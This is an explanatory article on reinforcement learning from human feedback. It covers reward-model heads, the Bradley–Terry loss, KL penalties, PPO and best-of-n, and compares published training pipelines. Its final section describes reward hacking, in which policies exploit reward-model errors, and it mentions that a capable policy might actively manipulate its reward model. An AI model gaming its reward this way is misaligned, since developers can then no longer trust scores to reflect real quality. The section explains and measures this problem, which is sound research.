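# Pretrained language models as policy and reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback

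## How does a pretrained language model become a policy and a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices. The first model then writes many new answers, the second model scores each one, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score well. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still describes this sequence of stages as standard.

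Both models usually begin as copies of a pretrained model, a network that has learned only to predict text. The policy writes answers and changes during training, while the reward model scores answers in place of a human. The two can start from different pretrained models, which can vary in size and come from different families, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The choice of pretrained models affects how good the final answers are and how easily the policy can get high scores without improving, which researchers call reward hacking.

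### A text predictor is already a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Llama 3 has one of about 128,000. Given the text so far, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to make the true next token more probable, by minimising the average of −log(probability of the true next token). Zeng and colleagues note that Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

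The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer as a whole has a probability of 0.18.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A pretrained language model already fits this definition if the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, whose pipeline most later work follows, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with a version of GPT-2 as their policy and tuned it. Before tuning, such a policy has no tendency to favour good answers over merely likely ones.

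### Demonstrations, then comparisons

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, called demonstrations. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The loss is the same as in pretraining, but computed only on the answer's tokens. They ran through the data 16 times. The loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first pass, which would normally be a reason to stop, but later passes still improved both reward-model scores and human ratings, so imitating demonstrations token by token is evidently not quite the same as writing what people like.

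The next step is to collect human comparisons of answers. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful. Choosing between two answers is also easier than writing an ideal one. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of four yields six preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one), and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together.

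The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which roughly limits how well any reward model can predict one person's choice. The comparisons covered 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

### One number in place of a vocabulary

Developers turn a text predictor into a reward model by changing its last layer. At each token position, the network computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. The list has 1,280 entries in the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026). In the text predictor, the last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row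 per vocabulary token, and the results become the next-token probabilities. In that GPT-2 model, the matrix has 50,257 rows of 1,280 weights, or about 64 million weights.

A reward model drops this matrix and puts a single row in its place, the scalar head. The hidden state h goes in and one number comes out:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here w is a list of 1,280 weights and b is a constant. The head starts from random values. The rest of the network keeps the weights of its starting checkpoint, the saved model from which training begins, and training then adjusts all of it and not only the new row. (Generative reward models, a more recent design, keep the vocabulary layer and write their verdict as text.)

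The reward model takes its score from the answer's last token, because a language model reads left to right and only the last position can draw on the whole answer. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an early OpenAI pipeline for summarising Reddit posts and printed the reward head's output at each token. For one summary, the values began −4.87, −4.47, −5.85 and were almost all negative until the end-of-text marker, where the value was 0.65. Only that last value is meaningful, because training doesn't use the others. An answer without an end marker therefore has no valid score, and Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed score of −1.

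### The Bradley–Terry loss

People supply choices, and the head has to supply numbers. A statistical model from 1952, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects the two. It gives each answer a hidden strength and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the gap between them:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training then maximises the probability of the choices people actually made. For a pair in which people preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is

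loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts the human's choice with a probability of σ(0.8), about 69%, and the loss is about 0.37. If the human had chosen the other answer, the model would have given that choice a probability of only 31%, and the loss would have been about 1.17. Worse predictions get larger corrections, because the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability the model gave the human's choice. It is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Developers usually make just one pass through the preference data because more passes tend to cause overfitting, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

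The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction and loss as any other pair 0.8 apart. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is optimal under the reward, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. Scores can therefore be compared only between answers to the same prompt. A 3 on one prompt and a 1 on another do not show that the first answer is better.

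The absolute level of a reward model's scores can shift from one training run to another. Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model four times with different random seeds. The average score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, while accuracy on held-out pairs varied by 0.3 percentage points. Developers usually set the zero point by hand to keep it stable. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

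The model also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, and the scalar head cannot represent disagreement among them. Liu and colleagues single out this assumption as a weak point, since annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

### Reward minus drift

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move would be to tune the policy for the highest possible average score. In practice the text falls apart. The reward model is reliable only on the sort of answer it saw in training, and a policy under pressure soon leaves that range. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

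maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant λ (β in many papers) sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. They add that in their style-writing tasks, where people judged only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

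This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

The best policy gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 as before, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 20%. The best policy raises that probability to 27% when λ is 2, 55% when λ is 0.5, and 99.9% when λ is 0.1.

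Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat KL-penalized training as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This view shows how much the result depends on the reference model, since an answer with zero probability under that model stays at zero whatever its reward.

The penalty can be weak for very unlikely answers. An answer with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward about 20.7 × λ higher than a near-certain answer's to become as probable under the optimal policy. At the λ of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, that is roughly one point, less than one standard deviation of their reward models' scores. In theory, the optimal policy could therefore be far from the reference model. Training rarely moves the policy that far, because a policy learns only from answers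 it writes, and it will almost certainly not write a one-in-a-billion answer in a million tries.

### One PPO update

Nobody can compute the optimum directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. The classic way to approach it is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that treats each token as a separate action. One update goes like this:

1. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch (512 prompts, in Huang and colleagues' set-up).
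2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The reference model runs over the same tokens, and each token pays a penalty of λ × log(policy probability / reference probability). The score itself arrives only at the last token.
3. A value network estimates, at every token, how much reward is still to come. The difference between what came and what the value network expected is, roughly, that token's advantage.
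4. The policy's weights move so that tokens with a positive advantage become likelier and tokens with a negative one less likely. PPO clips this step: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, pushing it further in the same direction earns nothing.
5. The value network trains on the rewards that actually came in. After a few passes over the batch (four here) the algorithm discards it, and the updated policy writes new answers.

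Huang and colleagues let their policies write a million answers in all, which comes to about 2,000 such rounds. The training data is on-policy, meaning that it consists of answers by the policy now in training and not by some other model. The price is memory. PPO can require four networks at once, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, point out:

| Network | Job | Usual starting checkpoint | During reinforcement learning |
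|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | SFT model | Changes |
| Reference model | Measures drift | SFT model | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | SFT model with a scalar head, then trained on preference pairs | Frozen |
| Value network | Predicts the reward still to come | Trained reward model | Changes |

These conventions are optional. Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from the language model before reinforcement learning, and returned to that starting point each time they retrained the reward model on new comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. They also found that PPO made the policy worse at some standard language tasks, and countered this by mixing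 next-token prediction on pretraining text into the updates.

Later methods use fewer networks. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which, like RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), drops the value network and compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers, while GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, divides by its standard deviation and keeps PPO's clipping. DPO (direct preference optimisation), from Rafailov and colleagues, also drops the separate reward model. It puts the closed-form optimum into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

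The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the value network is typically as large as the policy, which makes it worth dropping. The KL penalty has also become less common. Many developers who train models to reason using rewards from automatic answer checks switch the penalty off entirely, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025 version).

### Best-of-n

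A reward model can also improve answers without any change to the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This requires generating n times as much text for every prompt but no reinforcement learning, so it is a convenient way to try out a reward model.

Choosing the best of n shifts the distribution of answers just as training does, so it too has a KL divergence from the reference model. For years papers gave this as

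KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. That makes 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The divergence grows very slowly with n, so even a large n stays fairly close to the reference model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and not the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with only two answers, equally likely, one of which scores higher. However large n gets, the most that selection can do is to return the better answer every time, and that is a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6. It comes close to the truth when every single answer is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. Long free-form answers often meet that condition, and one-word answers do not.

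Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n can beat a single answer from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This is because, ignoring ties, the single answer and the n candidates all come from the same model and are equally likely to score highest. The limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. These wins are measured by the reward model's scores, and a human judge may see fewer.

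### Why both parts start from pretraining

Human comparisons carry very little information compared with pretraining text. A complete ranking of nine answers holds at most 18.5 bits, because there are 9! possible orders. Even if labelers had ranked nine answers for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts, the rankings would fit in about 76 kilobytes. That is too little data to teach a network English, let alone the facts and conventions that make one answer better than another.

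Pretraining supplies the reward model's hidden state. Ziegler and colleagues started from the language model "since the reward model needs to understand language". Liu and colleagues show that if the network below the head stayed fixed, reward training would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. A few thousand examples can train such a regression well when the inputs already encode tone, topic and accuracy, but would achieve very little if the inputs were noise.

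Pretraining enables the policy to write answers worth scoring. A randomly initialised network would write strings of unrelated tokens, all about equally bad, so the scores would not show it how to improve. A pretrained model with some SFT puts most of its probability on a handful of sensible tokens at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this makes the learning problem much easier than the ones PPO was built for, and their experiments on Pythia and Llama models support this. PPO's clipping was active less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no real difference. A far simpler policy-gradient method beat PPO on every pairing of model and dataset, by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate. Earlier researchers who found that simple methods of this kind failed on language had mostly started from random or weak models.

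An example from Huang and colleagues compares summaries from each stage of training. A Reddit user in a five-year relationship asks how to stop thinking about a friend. The pretrained model starts answering the post instead of summarising it, repeats itself, and gets a score of −6.7 from the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The SFT model writes one correct sentence with little detail and gets −3.4. The PPO policy includes the five years, the new feelings and the request for advice, and gets 2.9, well above the human-written summary at −1.7. The scores rise with each stage, as expected, though this is a single example scored by the reward model.

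The number of human comparisons needed depends on what the pretrained model can already do. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 to make GPT-2 continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the result to the untuned model's text 86% of the time. Using 20,000 comparisons barely improved the results. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the policies had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article and skip the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suggest that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that some labelers may have been checking for copied text as a shortcut.

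## Which models have published training pipelines used in the two roles?

Before 2025, most developers who published their pipelines used one model family in both roles, usually at the same size. But OpenAI's InstructGPT used a reward model 29 times smaller than its largest policy. Recent open pipelines more often use different models for the two roles. Nvidia, for example, trained policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters with a reward model of 72 billion. It did not use that reward model for mathematics or competitive programming, where a program can check the answer.

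### OpenAI, 2019 to 2022

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 as both policy and reward model. Their labelers picked the best of four answers. The team compared an online version of training with an offline one, in which labelers saw only answers from the untuned model. In the online version, labelers kept judging new answers as the policy changed, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time. On the simpler style tasks, the two versions performed about equally well.

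The next pipeline, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used larger GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The policy, reward model and value network were the same size, and the policy and reward model both started from the SFT model. The researchers returned to collecting labels in large batches and gave labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

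The 1.3B policy was trained with PPO against a reward model trained on this data. People preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger with only supervised training. Part of the gain came from the tuned policies writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference rates by about five points, but people still preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries in about 65% of comparisons.

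For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against a single 6B reward model. This saved computing power and avoided the instability of larger reward models. According to the paper's appendix, a 175B reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its instability made it a poor starting point for the value network. In early experiments, 6B reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and "led to equally strong PPO models". The team reports this only as a preliminary finding, so it is weak evidence that a small reward model is good enough in general.

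The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes the reward model as starting from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, but according to the appendix, the final version started from a 6B GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on public datasets for question answering and other language tasks, "mostly for historical reasons". The team got similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model.

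Labelers preferred the 175B policy's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3B policy, which was trained with a reward model more than four times its size, to the 175B GPT-3. In a separate test, the reward models generalized fairly well to new labelers, predicting their choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training data.

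### An open reproduction at three sizes

OpenAI did not release everything needed to reproduce its 2020 summarising pipeline. Huang and colleagues reconstructed it using Pythia, an open model family, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each size with four random seeds and used one learning rate throughout. Each reward model was the same size as its policy and started from the SFT model. The training split of the public dataset has 92,858 comparisons, more than the 64,832 Stiennon and colleagues reported.

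The reward models' accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose with size, from 62.8% to 66.9% to 68.9%. On the same pairs, the two larger sizes agreed with GPT-3.5 73% and 77% of the time, but the 1B models agreed only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Larger policies also did better. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the 1B runs went wrong during PPO, and their summaries were preferred less than 20% of the time even though their total reward had gone up.

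The same team compared ordinary reward models with DPO, in which the policy's probabilities imply a score for each answer. When both were trained on the same data in the same order, DPO's implied scores predicted human choices less accurately than the reward models did, at all three sizes and with all four seeds. A developer who tunes the policy with DPO may therefore still want a separate reward model for choosing among answers, and Meta built one for Llama 3.

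### Anthropic and preference-model pretraining

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) developed Anthropic's assistant using seven pretrained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they used only context distillation, with no demonstration stage. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt preceded every conversation.

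Anthropic trained its reward models, which it calls preference models, with an extra stage introduced in an earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons, the model learns to rank public text from Stack Exchange, Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors reverted as vandalism. People have already judged this material by voting on it or undoing it, so it needs no paid labelers. This stage, called preference-model pretraining, let the reward model learn much more from each human comparison and often raised its final accuracy.

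The benefit may be smaller for a stronger starting model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two starting points for a 72B reward model: the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, and WorldPM, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on about 15 million preference examples. WorldPM led early in training, but the ordinary model finished slightly ahead, with 95.2% against 94.1% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. Instruction tuning may already have taught it much of what the extra preference training would have added.

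Anthropic's crowdworkers made about 162,000 comparisons, of which about 118,000 were about helpfulness. For the other 44,000, the workers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two replies. As a result, the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and some early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

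Bai and colleagues retrained the policy and reward model roughly every week for about five weeks and gave the new policies to the crowdworkers, so that new comparisons covered the best answers available. To test whether this helped, they trained two 52B policies on equal amounts of data, one using 44,000 early comparisons and the other using an even mix of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. They also preferred the final assistant's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the team warns that this may not carry over to real tasks.

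### Meta: two reward models, then one

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes by far the largest set of human comparisons in these papers. Annotators made more than 1.4 million, and Meta added about 1.5 million from public datasets, over a million of them from Stack Exchange. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with up to 70B parameters. It initialized both from chat versions of Llama 2 so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy.

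Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, and Meta built this into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences, so the reward model is trained to leave a wider gap between the scores of a clearly better answer and the worse one. If the preferred answer scores 0.8 above the other, the loss is 0.37 without a margin and 0.80 with a margin of 1. The reward model's accuracy also varies with the strength of preference. On safety comparisons, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time when annotators found one answer significantly better, and 55.3% of the time when they saw hardly any difference.

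Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. The accuracy figures support the split only modestly. On safety comparisons, the safety model reached 64.5%, while the helpfulness model, whose training included some safety data, reached 62.8%. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model reached 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. Each model beat GPT-4 on the type of comparison it was trained for, where GPT-4 scored about 58% in both cases.

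Meta first tuned the policy with rejection sampling, which is best-of-n followed by training. The 70B policy trained on its own highest-scoring answers as if they were demonstrations, and smaller policies trained on the same answers. The third version got worse at some things, such as rhyming, after training only on answers from the version before it. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds. For the last version, it used PPO after rejection sampling.

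With Llama 3, Meta dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less computing power for large models and gave better results, especially on following precise instructions. Meta still trained a reward model, this time starting from the pretrained checkpoint. The procedure applies to the 405B model unless the paper notes otherwise, so the reward model was presumably that large as well. Each of six rounds went as follows:

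1. Annotators compared answers from two different models, and sometimes edited the better one to improve it further.
2. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It no longer used the margin, which had brought little benefit once the dataset grew.
3. The latest policy wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these selected answers, together with other data.
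5. DPO adjusted the result, mainly using the newest comparisons, because these were closest to what the policy was now writing.

In this design the reward model filters answers, and the policy never trains directly on the scores. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a KL divergence of at most 1.4, and choosing the best of 30 gives at most 2.4. In the two failed 1B runs of Huang and colleagues, PPO pushed the divergence to about 50 and 85.

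Meta also had Llama 3 itself rate training examples. Its ratings often disagreed with the reward model's, so Meta kept an example if either model rated it highly. For about a million synthetic programming conversations, Meta ran the code against tests and used only the conversations whose code passed. Training the 405B model on its own programming answers without such checks had not improved it and had sometimes made it worse.

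### Automatic checks take over part of the work

For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI started from Llama 3.1 models of up to 405B parameters and applied SFT, then preference tuning with DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The DPO pairs compared answers from the institute's own SFT models with answers from other language models. In the separate final stage, a program rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as whether the result of a calculation matches the known solution.

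Nvidia's 2025 pipeline combined a learned reward model with automatic checks. Wang and colleagues started with the pretrained 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3. After SFT, they ran five rounds of reinforcement learning on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair, in that order. They used GRPO without a KL penalty. Only the first round used the general reward model, which they built from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B because it was more accurate than smaller versions.

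The reward model was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgements. Nvidia made the rest without human comparisons. A language model rewrote a prompt so that it was slightly off topic, and a strong model answered the rewritten version. Nvidia then labelled that answer as a worse response to the original prompt than a weaker model's direct answer. Such pairs presumably make it harder for the reward model to identify the preferred answer by choosing the more polished one.

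The researchers kept mathematics and competitive programming out of the preference round because they trusted the reward model less than a checker on those subjects. When they included mathematics prompts in early experiments, the policy lost 2% on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They also took all their prompts from the reward model's own training data, since unfamiliar prompts could make training collapse. The preference round still improved the policy's mathematics and programming without prompts on those subjects. The researchers attribute this to shorter and less repetitive answers, which leave more of the length limit for useful reasoning.

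Over the whole pipeline, the 8B policy's score rose from 70.0 to 87.9 on ArenaHard, which uses a language model to judge open-ended answers. The 14B policy's score on a set of recent programming problems rose from 63.1 to 74.6, above the 73.3 scored by the 671B DeepSeek model that had written many of the policy's training examples. These gains come from all five rounds together, so they do not show how much the reward model contributed.

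In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the developers used an openly downloadable reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, instead of training their own, and collected no new human labels. They use it to score open-ended answers, which have no automatic check, and subtract a penalty that grows with the length of the answer. The prompts come from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's new answers, and the developers don't use the human choices in that dataset.

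Some reward models now write out a verdict instead of giving a scalar score. *RRC* (2026) compares the two kinds, using 3B and 8B Llama models as reward models for an 8B Llama policy. Both kinds were trained on HelpSteer3, one of the datasets Nvidia used. Many reward models are therefore trained on the same few public collections of human choices, and any quirks in how those people judged could spread to the models.

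### The pipelines side by side

| Pipeline | Policy | Reward model and starting checkpoint | Preferences | Algorithm | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2, 774M | 774M, from pretrained GPT-2 | 5,000 (style) or 60,000 (summaries) human best-of-four choices | PPO | 86% preference over the untuned model on style |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | GPT-3 type, 1.3B and 6.7B | Same size as policy, from SFT model | 64,832 human comparisons | PPO | 1.3B policy beat human-written summaries 61% of the time |
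| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-3, 1.3B to 175B | 6B, from GPT-3 tuned on public language tasks | Human rankings for 33,000 prompts | PPO | 175B policy beat GPT-3 85% of the time |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 13M to 52B | Up to 52B, after preference-model pretraining | About 162,000 human comparisons | PPO, with weekly retraining | Beat professional writers about 57% of the time |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Up to 70B | Two, up to 70B, from chat models | 1.4 million human comparisons, plus 1.5 million public ones | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Reward models predicted Meta's annotators better than GPT-4 did |
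| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | Same size as policy, from SFT model | 92,858 public human comparisons | PPO | Best 6.9B policy beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time (GPT-3.5 as judge) |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | 405B | Presumably 405B, from pretrained model | Human comparisons, collected over six rounds | Rejection sampling, then DPO | DPO outperformed PPO at lower cost |
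| *Tulu 3*, 2024 | Llama 3.1, up to 405B | None for preference tuning | Own SFT answers paired with other models' answers | DPO, then automatic checks | State of the art among open post-trained models at release |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 72B, from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | 82,000 pairs, part human and part synthetic | GRPO, then automatic checks | 8B policy rose from 70.0 to 87.9 on ArenaHard (whole pipeline) |

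The preference counts are not directly comparable. For example, the rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts could have produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Even so, the number of human comparisons clearly increased up to Llama 2, while Nvidia used far fewer two years later.

The reward model's size relative to the policy has both fallen and risen. The two were the same size in the first two pipelines, but the reward model was a twenty-ninth the size of the largest InstructGPT policy and nine times the size of Nvidia's 8B policy. Nvidia was tuning small policies, and much larger open models were available to score their outputs. A company tuning its own largest model has nothing bigger to use, so Nvidia's choice doesn't show that developers in general now prefer large reward models.

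Developers have not settled on one starting checkpoint for the reward model. They have used pretrained models, SFT models, chat models, models with preference pretraining, and finished reward models from other developers. Meta switched from a chat model to a pretrained one between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results from three different starting points, which suggests that the choice may often matter little, at least within one model family and size.

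AI labels were first used where human labelling was unpleasant or slow. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model to give feedback on harmlessness, so crowdworkers did not have to provoke and read harmful answers. But Meta still collected human comparisons in every round of Llama 3, and more than half of Nvidia's pairs came from human judgements.

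The number of reward models depends on how a developer handles conflicting goals. Anthropic trained one model on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It found that a model trained on only one of these did much worse than chance on the other, but that larger models handled the mixture better. Meta used two reward models for Llama 2 and a single general one for Llama 3. Nvidia's pipeline uses a learned reward model for open-ended answers and separate checks for mathematics and code.

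### What closed laboratories do not disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic published the model sizes, starting checkpoints and amount of preference data for their 2022 assistants. Companies with closed models now rarely release these details. The Allen Institute says it published the data, code and training steps of Tulu 3 because of the gap between open and closed recipes. For a typical closed flagship model, outsiders don't know how many parameters the policy or the reward model has, which checkpoint the reward model started from, how many comparisons people made, or what share of the labels came from AI. They may not even know whether the developer trained a separate reward model.

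The training details that do become public tend to be minor. Huang and colleagues cite a talk in which Andrej Karpathy mentioned that OpenAI's newer GPT systems take the reward from a dedicated special token instead of the end-of-text token. Developers that release a model's weights do not always publish how they trained it, either. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3.1, which can answer either immediately or after long reasoning, but Wang and colleagues note that it did not disclose how it trained the model to do both.

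## How does a policy come to exploit its reward model?

A reward model usually learns from comparisons of answers that an early version of the policy wrote, but during reinforcement learning it scores new answers that nobody has compared. Exploitation builds up step by step and needs no intent:

1. The reward model scores some answers too high and others too low, even among answers like those in its comparison data.
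2. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, both those that are good and those that the reward model overrates.
3. After many updates, the policy writes answers unlike those in the comparison data. The scores become less reliable there, and training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates most.

The result is reward hacking, or overoptimisation. Training keeps raising the proxy reward it optimises, while the gold reward, a better standard that takes more resources to measure, stalls or falls.

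Selecting the highest-scoring answers is enough to make the reward model's scores overstate their quality. As an invented example, suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will then score about 3.5 above average, with half of that coming from quality and half from error. The general rule for this case, given in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), is that quality's share of the gain in score equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance of the scores. If this were the only problem, harder optimisation would still improve quality, but by less than the score rose.

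Quality falls only if the reward model's errors change as the policy's answers change. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the comparison data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, which stops being true at some point. Or long answers may have been better only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding makes an answer longer but no better. A capable enough policy might also actively manipulate its reward model, but the researchers considered the models of 2022 too weak for that.

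### Two laws for the rise and fall

Measuring this decline with human judgements would take a great many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. During optimisation, they used the gold scores only to track the policy's real progress.

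With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The gain in gold reward, R, follows a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the losses grow. The researchers fitted both constants to their data, and the values differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. (Larger proxies have a smaller β, while a larger policy peaks at almost the same divergence.)

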